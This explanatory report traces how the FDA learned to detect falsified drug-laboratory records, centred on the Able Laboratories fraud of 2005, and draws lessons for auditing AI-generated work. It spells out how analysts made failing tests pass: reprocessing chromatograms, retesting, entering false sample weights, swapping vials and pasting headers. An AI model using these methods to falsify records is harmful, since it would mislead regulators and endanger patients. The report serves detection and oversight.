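# How Drug Regulators Learned to Detect Falsified Digital Records, and What It Suggests for Auditing AI-Generated Work

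## Why drug records are inspected, and what counts as falsification

Drug regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judge a medicine largely by the records its maker keeps. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* begins its case for factory rules with the fact that patients usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work. Testing the finished product provides limited assurance because the tests use up the tablets, so a manufacturer may test only 100 from a batch of 2 million. The rest go to patients on the assumption that the factory made all the tablets the same way and that the laboratory reported truthfully on the 100 it tested.

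US law regulates how a company makes a drug as well as the finished product. The minimum standards are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). The law classes any drug made in violation of them as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. An inspector who arrives months after a batch has shipped did not see anyone weigh, mix or test it, so has to rely on the records that staff wrote or instruments stored.

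Everything then depends on data integrity, which means that records are complete, consistent and accurate over their whole life, so that people can rely on them. Data integrity can fail through falsification, which is deliberately creating, changing, deleting or omitting data so that a record misstates what happened.

### One result, from the instrument to the regulator

Take a basic question about a tablet, how much active ingredient it contains. An analyst grinds up some tablets, dissolves the powder and injects a little of the solution into a chromatograph. The instrument pushes the liquid through a packed column, which holds back some substances longer than others, so that they pass a detector one after another. Plotted against time, the detector's signal shows a peak for each substance. The chromatography data system, the software that runs the instrument and stores its signal, draws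 a baseline under the peak and measures the area above it. The analyst does the same with a reference solution of known strength, and the software calculates:

content (% of label) = 100 × (sample peak area ÷ reference peak area) × (reference concentration ÷ concentration the sample should have)

If the approved limits run from 90 to 110 percent, a result of 89 is an out-of-specification result, and the company must investigate it before setting it aside. If the analyst moves the baseline so that the peak gains 2 percent in area, the 89 becomes a passing 90.8. Moving the baseline is sometimes justified because the software has put it in the wrong place.

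The stored signal is the raw data, the original record of the measurement. The software can also keep the settings, the analyst's name and an audit trail, which is a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. Some of this detail is lost each time the result is passed on. *Data Integrity in the FDA-Regulated Laboratory* (McCulloch, Woodson and Long, 2014) describes how results move from the chromatography data system into a second program that manages the laboratory's information. Staff may then copy them into a batch file, and into a table in an application to sell the drug. An FDA reviewer sees one number among hundreds, such as 90.8, and can't tell from the number alone whether it was falsified. Companies can have the same problem when they review their own results. Unger's *FDA Data Integrity Enforcement Trends and Practical Mitigation Measures* lists, as a common failing,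 reviewing the printed chromatogram without ever considering the electronic data behind it.

### Who checks, and what they can do about it

A drug company's quality unit is the first group with a duty to catch a bad result, and it has the authority to approve or reject procedures, records and batches. It works mostly from files, which do not always match what the laboratory wrote. FDA described one such mismatch in a 2000 warning letter to Schein Pharmaceuticals, excerpted by Redica, a company that tracks drug regulation. Schein's microbiologists had emailed the quality managers their reports on two lots of injectable penicillin that failed sterility tests because of mold. The versions in the managers' official reports differed significantly from the originals.

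FDA's own staff inspect factories for several reasons. On a preapproval inspection, they check a factory and its data before the agency approves an application. On a general inspection, they check whether the factory follows CGMP. They make a for-cause inspection when they have a specific suspicion, for example from a tip or a complaint. At the end of an inspection, they give the company any observations on a Form 483, which can be long. In 1992, the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories received forms with seventy-five criticisms at one plant and forty-seven at another, according to *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey).

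A Form 483 lists what inspectors observed and is not a finding that the company broke the law. If FDA concludes that it did, the agency can send a warning letter stating the violation and demanding correction, and it publishes these letters. FDA can also ask a judge to let officials seize the drugs or to order the company to stop violating the rules, and it can bring criminal cases that can end in fines or jail. It generally cannot force a drug recall, though companies usually agree to one. FDA can seek a seizure or a court order without direct evidence that the drug itself is defective, so bad manufacturing practice alone, including bad record-keeping, can bring a company to court.

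### From trust to audit

Until the generic drug scandal of the late 1980s, FDA largely took companies' word for the data in their applications. A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, and its maker must show that the copy behaves like the original in the body. In June 1989 Vitarine Pharmaceuticals admitted that it had passed this test for a blood pressure drug by putting the brand-name product, Dyazide, into its own capsules and submitting those. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug* quotes John Dingell, the congressman leading an investigation of FDA, complaining that the study had compared Dyazide with itself. Rechecking the calculations would not have exposed the substitution, because the data could be accurate measurements of the wrong drug.

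Other companies used cruder methods. Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), by a former member of FDA's generic drug office, recalls production records that showed several products being made on the same machine at the same time, and secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and eleven generic companies had falsified data in their applications, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The agency's new commissioner, David Kessler, told a Senate committee that "it is imperative that we audit the data". The Los Angeles Times' *New Commissioner Vows to Restore Integrity to FDA* reports that he also promised more criminal investigators and more training for all investigators.

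FDA had already begun preapproval inspections in 1990. Under the program's later instructions, which McCulloch and colleagues quote, inspectors are to compare the raw data with the application and verify that the company submitted all the relevant data. The early results were poor. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pre-Approval Inspections Result in 62% "Turndown" Rate* also reported serious manufacturing deficiencies in about one in three inspections. Those figures cover every kind of deficiency, so they are little help in estimating how common fraud was.

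FDA published its fraud policy in September 1991, and it became known as the Application Integrity Policy. It applies when a pattern of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about whether a company's data are reliable. FDA then ordinarily puts off scientific review of the company's pending applications until it has checked that the data are genuine. A company that wants to replace false data must file a new application, and a top executive should certify that it is truthful. FDA also expects the company to remove the people involved from authority over such matters, hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, and pass a reinspection.

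One commenter objected that the policy would delay applications unrelated to the fraud. FDA replied that, in its experience, every company that had given agency employees illegal gratuities had also submitted fraudulent data, and that when investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one application, they usually found more in others. These companies were already under suspicion, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Still, it gave FDA a reason to treat fraud in one application as evidence about a company's other applications.

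### Testing until something passes

Honest laboratories also get bad results and repeat tests, and the Barr case was about how much retesting they may do. The government argued in 1992 that any single out-of-specification result fails the batch. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further testing confirms the result. In February 1993, Judge Alfred Wolin rejected the government's definition but required much more than Barr wanted. Before anyone retests, the analyst and a supervisor must review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and keep a written account. The company may then retest, up to a stopping point it has fixed in advance. Three passes out of four tests, or five out of six, would not overcome an unexplained failure, though seven out of eight might.

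An analyst who retests until a sample passes can make a bad batch look good. Suppose a batch fails four tests in five, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one pass within ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the analyst records only that pass, nothing in the file shows that the batch is bad. Averaging can hide a failure in a similar way. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey gave the example of results of 89, 89 and 92 against a lower limit of 90. Two of the results are below the limit, but the average is exactly 90. An expert witness told the court that such results call for more testing.

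Wolin ordered Barr to recall batches of seven medicines but refused to shut the company down, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993) reports. The FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and worked parts of it into its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. To apply the ruling, though, an inspector must be able to find the tests that a company threw away, which can be harder with computer records because a deleted file may leave no trace, while a page torn from a bound notebook leaves a stub.

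### The electronic records rule

In 1991, drug companies asked FDA how paperless systems could fit the CGMP rules. FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), issued on March 20, created 21 CFR Part 11 in response. The rule let companies stay on paper. Those that relied on electronic records had to show that their systems worked as intended, limit access to authorized people, give each person a unique electronic signature, and use computer-generated audit trails.

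In the explanation it published with the rule, FDA warned that someone could change an entry in a database, destroy the original and leave no trace. A forger working on paper usually leaves evidence, and investigators had long experience of finding it. FDA conceded that nobody had yet fully developed comparable methods for electronic records. Companies therefore had to meet the requirements before inspectors had much practice in checking them.

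In 2003, FDA issued separate guidance on the scope of Part 11, and some later accounts mistakenly give that year for the rule itself. The guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), announced that FDA would not enforce the Part 11 requirements for audit trails, validation, record retention and copying while it reconsidered the rule. The older record-keeping rules stayed in force, but a laboratory that printed its results and relied on the paper would generally fall outside Part 11 if the paper met those older rules. This gave inspectors who were used to reading printouts little reason to examine the computer records.

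### Falsification, error and missing records

Suppose an inspector finds two passing results in a batch file, but the instrument's log shows three injections. The missing result was a failing 89. If the analyst deleted it because it failed, that is falsification. It is also falsification if the analyst kept the result on the computer but left it out of the report to make the batch look better than it was.

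The analyst may also have made an ordinary laboratory error, such as using the wrong reference solution, miscalculating or mismeasuring. An analyst who notices the error and discards the run without recording why has broken the rules, but has not necessarily tried to deceive anyone.

If anyone can change a record, or if analysts share a password, the inspector cannot tell who removed the 89. At Schein, according to the letter that Redica reprints, unauthorized people could edit data. Such weak controls are a serious failing and create an opportunity for fraud, but they do not prove that anyone committed it. The file may also have gone missing because nobody made a backup.

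The section number cited in these cases does not by itself show whether anyone lied. Unger describes two regulations that FDA often cites. Section 211.68 covers control of computers and other equipment. FDA cites Section 211.194, on laboratory records, when companies falsify results, destroy data or have no data to support a result.

Commenters on the 1991 policy asked FDA to act only where it could show intent to defraud. FDA refused, because sloppiness and inadvertent errors can also make data unreliable. This approach seems right for deciding whether to trust an application, but it works less well for counting frauds, since a rise in data integrity citations could mean more lying, worse record-keeping or better inspectors.

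A record can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Here, a file has factual integrity if its figures match the original records, and contextual integrity if the surrounding records show that nothing relevant was left out. The file that includes the two passes but omits the 89 has only factual integrity.

### The question for AI

AI-generated work means documents, code, analyses or research that an AI system produces wholly or largely and that someone else relies on. The amount of it is growing, and it tends to look finished whether or not it is correct. Its reader is in a position similar to that of the FDA reviewer with a table of results, and someone must be able to check the records behind the table. Drug regulators had to build that ability, here called audit capacity, which consists of trained people, methods, accessible records and legal powers to act on findings. The rest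 of this report examines how they built it, how well it worked and how much of it would carry over to AI.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Vitarine admits substituting the brand-name drug for its own |
| 1990 | FDA begins preapproval inspections |
| 1991 | FDA adopts the Application Integrity Policy |
| 1993 | A federal court rules on retesting in the Barr case |
| 1997 | FDA issues Part 11 on electronic records |
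| 2003 | FDA issues guidance narrowing Part 11's scope |
| 2005 | FDA inspectors uncover the Able Laboratories fraud |
| 2010 | FDA announces a pilot program on data integrity in routine inspections |
| 2015 | The UK regulator publishes data integrity guidance |
| By 2026 | The first cases of AI-generated records in drug manufacturing come to light |

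## Able Laboratories, 2005: how failing tests were made to pass and how inspectors found out

Able Laboratories made generic drugs in New Jersey, including heart medicines, psychiatric drugs and prescription painkillers. It grew from about 60 employees in 1996 to more than 400 in 2005, and its sales nearly doubled from 2002 to 2004. Able attributed the sales growth mainly to its growing list of FDA approvals, according to a complaint that the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2007), filed against its former head of quality. Four FDA inspectors arrived on May 2, 2005. During an inspection that took 29 days, spread over two months, they compared the laboratory's paper records with the data on its computers.

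The Form 483 that FDA (2005) issued at the end of the inspection contains twelve observations. Much of it pairs the result that the laboratory first obtained with the one it reported. One example comes from a dissolution test, in which an analyst stirs a tablet in liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved after a set time. A tablet of atenolol, a heart drug, released 30.9 percent, but the laboratory reported 102.8 percent.

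The table gives some of the pairs. FDA blacked out many of the limits before publishing the form, so three of the limits in the table come from *How Able Are You?* (LCGC Europe, 2007), an analysis by the chromatography consultant R.D. McDowall.

| Product and test | First result | Reported result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, dissolution of one tablet | 30.9% | 102.8% | at least 85% |
| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, dissolution of one tablet | 72.8% | 98.5% | at least 80% |
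| Acetaminophen with codeine, variation in codeine between tablets | 8.3% | 5.5% | below 6.0% |
| Diphenoxylate with atropine, strength at one spot in the powder blend | 158.3% | 101.6% | 85–115% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories (5 mg), unknown impurities at three months | 0.32% | 0.05% | at most 0.2% |
| Extended-release methylphenidate, dissolved in the first hour | 48.9% | 43.4% | blacked out |

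*Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (McDowall, 2025) gives the atenolol limit as 90 percent, while the Form 483 gives it as 85 percent, but the tablet fails under either limit. The methylphenidate result was lowered because an extended-release tablet should release its drug slowly, and this one released it too fast.

### How the laboratory changed its results

When a test failed, Able's analysts usually tried the easiest remedy first. According to LCGC Europe, they reinterpreted the signal they already had, then analyzed the same sample again, and finally took a new sample.

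An analyst reinterprets a signal by changing the processing method, the saved settings that determine where the software starts and ends each peak and where it draws the baseline. The inspectors found that an analyst had done this repeatedly for a batch of acetaminophen with codeine until the batch passed, without recording the original method in the notebook. The batch had failed on relative standard deviation, which expresses how much individual tablets differ as a percentage of their average. If three tablets measure 90, 100 and 110 percent of the labeled strength, their relative standard deviation is 10 percent. By using different settings for different tablets, an analyst could raise the lowest result by 4 percent of its value and cut the highest by 4 percent, which would reduce the deviation to about 6 percent. The average would hardly move, and neither change would look large on a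 printout.

Re-injecting means running the same solution through the instrument again. The second result should be close to the first, so this mostly helps when a test fails narrowly. Testing a new sample gives the analyst a better chance of a pass, since tablets in a batch differ. Able's own procedure, like the Barr ruling, required the number of retests to be fixed in advance. If the original chemist took part, a second chemist had to do at least 60 percent of them. For one lot of methylphenidate, the inspectors found no planned number of retests and no second chemist.

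The sample weight can be changed with a few keystrokes. Before dissolving powdered tablets, the analyst weighs the powder and types the weight into the software, which uses it to work out how concentrated the solution should be. Entering too low a weight makes the software expect less drug, so the amount it finds looks larger:

reported content = true content × (true weight ÷ entered weight)

The 483 gives two results for one propoxyphene batch, 89.9 percent and 95.9 percent. The inspectors found that the analyst had kept changing the sample weight until the result passed, and that the original weight was not in the notebook. The 483 does not give the weights, but an entry about 6 percent too low would have been enough. For example, if the analyst weighed out 200 mg and entered 187.5 mg, a true content of 89.9 percent would be calculated as 89.9 × (200 ÷ 187.5), or 95.9 percent. A supervisor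 who checked the arithmetic on paper would have found no mistake.

Analysts also substituted vials. The instrument draws each solution from a vial on a tray, and the software labels the result from a list the analyst typed in. If someone puts a solution from a good tablet in the position assigned to a bad one, the instrument measures it correctly, but the software stores the result under the wrong name. This is a small-scale version of what Vitarine did with Dyazide. An audit trail cannot show what was in a vial, but it can show that the laboratory had already tested a sample under the same name and got a very different result.

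The last technique was to cut and paste the header printed above a chromatogram, which identifies the injection and its place in the run. In the propoxyphene dissolution test, tablets 1 and 5 had failed, and their reported results came from other injections. The printouts of those injections would have looked out of order, so analysts cut and pasted the headers to make all the injections appear in sequence. Since this was not needed to get a passing result, its only use was to mislead anyone reading the printouts, which suggests that the analysts expected their work to be reviewed on paper.

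The form does not link every pair of results to a technique. LCGC Europe notes that raising a result from 72.8 to 98.5 percent takes far more than repositioning a baseline. The atenolol result more than tripled, so a different vial or tablet is the more likely explanation.

Carelessness or poor training could explain some of the other observations, but not why someone would paste a new header onto a chromatogram. For example, Able did not routinely train its analysts in the procedure for out-of-specification results, and FDA wrote that this contributed to those results going unreported.

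### Why earlier inspections missed it

Inspectors had visited Able many times before. Redica Systems' *Able Laboratories Inc.* lists thirteen known inspections of Able's South Plainfield plant, including visits in February 2004, August 2004 and February 2005. The February 2005 visit produced its own Form 483, about ten weeks before the inspection that exposed the fraud. Able had also passed several preapproval inspections. McDowall attributes this to inspectors concentrating on paper records, which appeared adequate, and not looking at the electronic records behind them.

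Comparing an application with its raw data before approval works only if the inspector has the real raw data, and at Able the notebooks were false too. When FDA (2012) barred Shashikant Shah, the company's former vice president for quality, from the industry, it said he had directed false entries in chemists' notebooks and in the matching binders for a lithium tablet, which FDA had approved in April 2003. An inspector who compared the notebooks with the binders would have found that they agreed.

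Able even used selected data to get rid of a test. In March 2004 it asked FDA for permission to stop checking whether the powder for its propoxyphene tablets was evenly mixed. It submitted passing results but left out the initial failures for twelve batches, so the submission lacked contextual integrity even if the reported results were genuine measurements. FDA granted the request in September 2004.

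In one of the omitted results, a powder sample from the top left of the blender contained 238.5 percent of the expected propoxyphene and 218.9 percent of the expected acetaminophen. Bad mixing would be more likely to leave too much of one ingredient and too little of the other, so the analyst may simply have weighed out too much powder. A proper investigation might have found that mistake and cleared the sample honestly. The company didn't investigate, so nobody could tell whether that part of the batch was sound.

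Paper records also contained signs of possible falsification. The master record for a trial batch of hydrocodone tablets had the wrong range for tablet thickness, which someone had corrected by hand. A research data sheet listed 60 tablets whose thickness fitted the wrong range, but tablets kept from the batch fitted the correct range when they were measured in June 2005. FDA concluded only that it had no assurance of accurate recording, but it looks as though someone filled in the sheet to match the wrong range. The inspectors also found large unexplained gaps in the numbering of laboratory notebooks.

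The company's own checks failed because the people responsible for them took part in the fraud. Requiring a second person to review each result gives little protection when that person also wants it falsified. The U.S. Department of Justice charged that in late 2004 Shah told Dilip Patel, a supervisor, to have methylphenidate results falsified, and that Patel passed the order to a chemist. Patel, whose job included making sure that chemists investigated failing results, became quality control manager on January 1, 2005. The SEC alleged that Shah had both given and received such orders.

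McDowall blames senior management for making it clear that people would lose their jobs if any batch failed. PrincetonInfo's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, which summarizes a two-month investigation by the Star-Ledger newspaper, adds that nineteen of the chemists had come from India on work visas and had to stay employed to remain in the country.

### What the insiders changed

Accounts differ on who exposed the fraud. LCGC Europe reports that an employee contacted FDA, which prompted the inspection. The Star-Ledger reports that a recently hired chemist found tablets that had failed a shelf-life test and took them to Iva Klemick, the manager of quality assurance. Klemick and three recently recruited executives then told the FDA officer leading the investigation that supervisors and chemists had falsified tests and tampered with computer data. Able's bankruptcy lawyer described this as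 the company reporting itself. The SEC (2007) also credited an internal review with the discovery when it announced its case against Shah.

These accounts are compatible if an employee's tip brought the inspectors in and the executives confirmed it after the inspectors arrived. The order of events is uncertain, but in every account the decisive information came from inside Able, and McDowall writes that "FDA did not discover the fraud."

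Shortly before, on April 5, 2005, Able had begun recalling two lots of prochlorperazine suppositories, and FDA listed the reason as impurity failures at 18 months. Inspectors found in the computer files that the stronger suppositories had already exceeded the impurity limit at three, six and twelve months, and that the laboratory had reported a pass each time. The recall notice gave an accurate reason but omitted that Able had known about the problem for fifteen months. An outsider reading it would have thought that the product had deteriorated late in its shelf life and that the company had responded properly.

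A laboratory that has released thousands of batches has far more injections on file than four inspectors can examine, and on a routine visit they have no particular reason to open one rather than another. Once insiders had described tampering with computer data, the inspectors had grounds to spend weeks searching the chromatography data system for failures that were missing from the notebooks.

### What the software kept

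The system at Able was a product called Empower. McDowall reports that its audit trail was switched on at installation and that users could not switch it off. The software also kept every result. According to LCGC Europe, if an analyst reprocessed a signal three times, the database held three separately identified results, each with an entry in an audit trail. These two features allowed the inspectors to trace each change from the original measurement to the number in the report.

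If the software had saved only the final result, inspectors would have had to work out which settings the analyst had used, recreate them and process the signal again. They might have managed this for a few batches they already suspected. Instead, the stored results included the failing number itself, which is much harder for a company to dispute than an inspector's recalculation.

Able's quality unit could have done the same at any time. In its first observation, FDA cited the unit for not reviewing electronic data before releasing batches and for not reviewing the audit trails. McDowall identifies this as the first citation for not reviewing audit trails. The CGMP regulations do not mention audit trails, and FDA was not enforcing Part 11's requirement for them. McDowall traces the new expectation to an older rule that requires a second person to check that the original laboratory records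 are accurate and complete. From Able onward, FDA took "original records" to include the electronic data and the relevant audit trail entries, which greatly changed what companies had to do even though the wording of the rule stayed the same.

Few quality departments were ready to audit computer systems. LCGC Europe describes an unspoken fear of doing so among quality assurance staff, who preferred signed paper. The fear had some basis, because many audit trails were nearly unintelligible to anyone who did not know the software well. Empower could be configured to highlight places where a person had intervened in the processing, a feature that was more useful to FDA than to the laboratory in the Able case.

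The failing propoxyphene result of 89.9 percent came from a reporting period that ended in July 2002, so it had been in Able's files for almost three years when the inspectors arrived. FDA staff visited the plant at least three times in the meantime. Detection required an original record that the falsifiers could not erase, a person able to read it and a reason to look. Only the record was in place throughout. The four inspectors evidently could read the system once they had been told to distrust the paper records, so at Able the lack of a reason to look probably mattered more than any lack of skill. Skill was scarcer across FDA as a whole, and when the agency later rewrote its preapproval inspection program to include data integrity audits, it allowed time to train its inspectors before the new version took effect.

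### The recall and the prosecutions

On May 19, 2005, Able stopped all shipments, and its share price fell 75 percent in a day. Four days later it announced that it was halting production and recalling its entire product line, a total of 3,184 batches. The size of the recall reflects lost trust in the laboratory, and the number of falsified batches is unknown. The main list in the Form 483 has only 22 entries, which FDA presents as examples. Once inspectors had shown that the laboratory routinely replaced failing results, a passing result was little evidence that any other batch had actually passed.

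Able accounted for 45 of the 254 products in FDA's recall listings for 2005, according to Pink Sheet's *Able Labs Recall Of All Marketed Products Boosts 2005 Drug Recall Total* (2006). Those 45 products were about half of the increase over 2004.

The Form 483 records that Able had withdrawn "at least five" generic drug applications by the end of the inspection, while LCGC Europe gives seven. In January 2006, FDA withdrew its approval of 43 Able applications at the company's request, after Able had stopped selling the drugs. This figure is probably higher because it includes the rest of Able's business, while the earlier ones count the first applications Able gave up over false data.

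Able proposed to revalidate the data in its existing applications so it could sell its drugs again. Pink Sheet's *Able Labs To Withdraw Seven ANDAs; Data Integrity Concerns Cited* reports that FDA refused and required new applications with new data, which could take up to 18 months. The company could not survive that long without income. It filed for bankruptcy in July and sold most of its assets in December.

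Six people from the quality control department pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2007. In their plea agreements, they described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company," to forge laboratory records and win FDA approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). Prosecutors said the conspiracy began in 1999. Shah also admitted conspiring to commit securities fraud. The SEC calculated that he had made $909,000 by selling Able shares while knowing what the laboratory was concealing. McDowall reports that Shah went to prison for 18 months, and that three chemists who had supervised testing under him received two years' probation and fines.

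In April 2012 FDA barred these four men for five years from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application. Patel, who had received probation and a $3,000 fine, asked for a hearing and denied falsifying data, although he had pleaded guilty to it. FDA rejected his request and imposed the same five-year ban in *Dilip Patel; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2018), thirteen years after the inspection.

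## How inspectors learned to audit electronic records

Insiders at Able told FDA's inspectors not to trust the paper records. FDA could not count on such help at other companies, so it needed inspectors who could find falsified results in a laboratory's software without a tip. The agency wrote its method into Compliance Program 7346.832, the instructions its staff follow during preapproval inspections.

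These instructions already covered fraud fourteen months before the Able inspection began. FDA's *Pre-Approval Inspections / Investigations* (2004) required inspectors to confirm that the data in an application were authentic and to audit some of the raw data in every inspection. FDA suggested looking for those data in research and development test logs and referred inspectors to a 1993 guide to laboratories.

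Much of the 2004 version was about collecting tablets. Inspectors sampled the batch that had been compared with the brand-name drug, taking tablets from both the applicant and the laboratory that ran the comparison. FDA also obtained the brand-name product directly from its maker, so it could test whether an applicant had passed off another company's drug as its own, as Vitarine had. These samples did little to expose falsified test results like Able's. McDowall (2019), in *Do You Understand the FDA’s Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections?*, counts seven preapproval inspections of Able that found no falsification.

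### The 2010 rewrite and the training

FDA issued a new version in May 2010. It gave inspectors three objectives: to judge whether the factory was ready for commercial production, to check that its methods matched the application, and to audit the integrity of the data. McDowall writes that inspectors then concentrated on computer systems and treated paper as incidental. In July, FDA announced a series of inspections to find out how well drug companies understood and followed Part 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA to Conduct Inspections to Evaluate Industry’s Electronic Signatures Compliance* (2010).

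According to McDowall, the new program became fully effective in May 2012, and FDA used the preceding two years partly to train its inspectors. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2023) also places the training before a 2012 start. That date may rest on a misreading, though. FDA prints both an implementation date and a "completion date" on these programs, and McDowall took the completion date on the 2019 version, September 16, 2022, as the day it would be fully effective. FDA issued the next version, *Preapproval Inspections* (2022), on that day, which suggests that the completion date shows when a version is due for replacement. The two dates are four years apart on FDA's *Medical Device PMA Preapproval and PMA Postmarket Inspections* (2012). If May 2012 was also a completion date, inspectors may have started using the new method in 2010 and learned much of it on the job.

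Some of the teaching came from an outside data integrity consultant, Monica Cahilly. In February 2009, FDA invited her to speak to compliance staff at its drug center about "Detecting Aberrant GxP Data and Handling Practices". (GxP means the good practice rules for manufacturing, laboratories and clinical trials.) ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, says in its biography *Monica J. Cahilly* that she taught data integrity investigations to FDA from 2010 through 2015.

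Cahilly had also worked on cases under the Application Integrity Policy and on audits under court-approved settlements. A consultant hired to look for fraud at a company can spend far longer in its files than an inspector who visits for a week or two. Since 1991, FDA has made suspect companies hire outside consultants, which probably helped create the expertise that it later brought in to teach its own staff.

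FDA does not appear to have published a syllabus for the training, and there seems to be no public record of how many inspectors took it or whether FDA tested them afterward. McDowall says only that it covered ways to inspect electronic records in the various data systems that drug laboratories use. Nobody outside FDA can therefore tell how much its inspectors learned in class and how much from practice. This matters for training new staff, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has reported that FDA has many relatively inexperienced investigators.

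### A data integrity audit, step by step

The current version is FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), issued in June and effective August 10. Every preapproval inspection must include a data integrity audit, and inspectors investigate further if they find problems. In an invented example, a company has applied to sell a new tablet. The approved limits for its active ingredient are 90 to 110 percent of the labeled strength, and the application reports 93 percent after twelve months in storage.

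Before the visit, the lead inspector reads the manufacturing section of the application and the Form 483s from earlier inspections. The lead also asks the FDA scientists reviewing the application whether they doubt any of the data.

The team then chooses which data to audit, either picking important data sets or selecting some at random. FDA recommends auditing the tests for stability in storage, dissolution, differences between tablets, and impurities in the active ingredient. A failure in any of these can delay approval or shorten a product's shelf life, so staff may be tempted to hide it. In the invented case, the inspectors pick the twelve-month stability result.

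Next, inspectors compare the reported number with the raw data. The software holds a sample peak with an area of 930 and a reference peak with an area of 1,000, and both solutions had the intended concentration. The result is 100 × (930 ÷ 1,000), or 93 percent, which matches the figure in the application.

An inspector who stopped there would find nothing wrong, so inspectors look at the whole injection sequence, the list of everything the instrument ran, in order. Each run takes 20 minutes. The stored files are from runs that started at 10:00, 10:20, 11:00 and 11:20, with no file from 10:40. The reported result comes from the 11:00 run. The analyst may have paused to fix a leak, or may have deleted a result. In this case the audit trail shows that someone injected the same batch at 10:40, got 87 percent and deleted the file.

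Some laboratories have no audit trail. *Inspection Trends* (Mrak, 2015), a talk by an FDA investigator, quotes a warning letter about a laboratory whose software did not record changes. Inspectors found multiple copies of raw data files in the recycle bin of a computer attached to an instrument. Two monitors in the laboratory had notes on them reading "Do Not Delete Any Data". At another plant, staff had torn up production records and thrown them in a trash can. Inspectors followed up and found that the batches had failed a test of how evenly the powder was mixed.

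When inspectors find a discrepancy, they identify the employees involved and establish what each did or failed to do. They ask whether the company replaced a failing result with a passing one without a proper investigation, and whether it had good grounds for rejecting an out-of-specification result. If the notebook for the 10:40 run describes a cracked vial and a supervisor approved the repeat, the deletion was probably just bad record-keeping. Five more deletions in the audit trail, all of failing results, would be much harder to explain innocently. If everyone in the laboratory shares a login, as at another company in Mrak's talk, the inspectors depend on what staff tell them.

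The lead inspector must state in the inspection report whether the findings cast doubt on the submitted data, and FDA's field office must alert the reviewers promptly. The team also decides whether to widen the inspection. If it sees a pattern, it should consider checking drugs from the same factory that are already on the market. If the data for those drugs are also unreliable, FDA treats every product made there as suspect, and its inspection office should consider recommending a for-cause inspection or using the Application Integrity Policy. Different FDA offices assess the risks to marketed drugs and pending applications in parallel.

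FDA has expected since 1991 that finding one fraud will lead it to others, so it widens inspections. In a conference talk reported in Citeline's *Data Integrity And The Iceberg Concern*, Carmelo Rosa, who directed the drug center's division of international drug quality, said such findings are rarely isolated.

The audit instructions fill only about two pages and do not explain how to search any particular software. An inspector must already know that a deleted file may still be in the recycle bin, or where a given program stores its record of changes, so FDA could not have solved its problem just by issuing a new document.

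### Factual and contextual integrity

The hypothetical result of 93 percent has factual integrity because the original chromatogram gives the same number as the application. FDA uses almost the same example in a footnote, where an inspector can calculate the submitted value directly from a peak area. The file lacks contextual integrity because it omits the 87 percent result. FDA's example of a record with contextual integrity is an injection sequence that includes all the samples and shows no failing values.

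Checking factual integrity is fairly mechanical, since the inspector starts with a number and looks for its source. To check contextual integrity, the inspector must find out what else should exist. Records that nobody thought of as test data, such as warehouse records, can help. Suppose a company bought 100 kg of an active ingredient and has 40 kg left, but its files describe only two batches that used 25 kg each. The company may have used the missing 10 kg in a batch that failed and then discarded the records. FDA therefore counts both unexplained ingredient losses and missing records as reasons to question the context of an application.

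Inspectors used this method before the 2010 rewrite. In 2004, FDA warned inspectors that some companies had made small batches for their studies and described them as large ones. If a company says it made 100,000 tablets of 50 mg each, it needed at least 5 kg of active ingredient. A delivery record for 1 kg shows that the claim is false, even if every test result is genuine.

FDA's 2026 list of possible signs of data integrity problems includes:

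- changes to original records, for example with correction fluid
- repeated analyses of the same sample without a good reason
- batches left out of the stability program, perhaps because they would have failed
- backdated stability tests
- results from an earlier batch used in place of tests on a new one
- tablets from a human study that differ in color, shape or embossing from the samples kept in reserve
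- a factory that does not actually make the drug as the application describes

In the last case, inspectors consider whether the factory seems able to do the work. If it doesn't, a subcontractor unknown to FDA may be making the drug. Some other entries on the list, such as inventing a result without doing the test, are misconduct rather than signs of it. Inspectors would have to infer that misconduct from other evidence, such as an instrument log with no run on the day of the supposed test.

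### Why skill can matter more than volume

FDA could try to catch more falsification by having inspectors read more records or by teaching them to recognize more of what they read. A simple model shows how the two compare. Suppose that falsified records make up a share *p* of all records, and that an inspector recognizes a share *q* of the falsified records that he or she sees. The chance that any one record leads to a find is then *pq*. The chance of finding nothing in *n* records is (1 − *pq*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

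chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

The table is an illustration that assumes 1 percent of records are falsified. Nobody has measured either share for real inspections.

| Share of falsified records recognized (*q*) | 300 records read | 600 records read | 3,000 records read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 78% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 45% | 95% |

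An inspector who recognizes only one in ten falsified records has to read about 3,000 records to have the same chance of finding one as a perfect inspector who reads 300. FDA is unlikely to make up for weak skills by having inspectors read more. Mrak recalls a respected colleague saying in 1991 that a routine inspection covers about 5 percent of a manufacturer's operations. This was a rough guess, but even if the true figure is several times higher, inspectors cannot read ten times as much.

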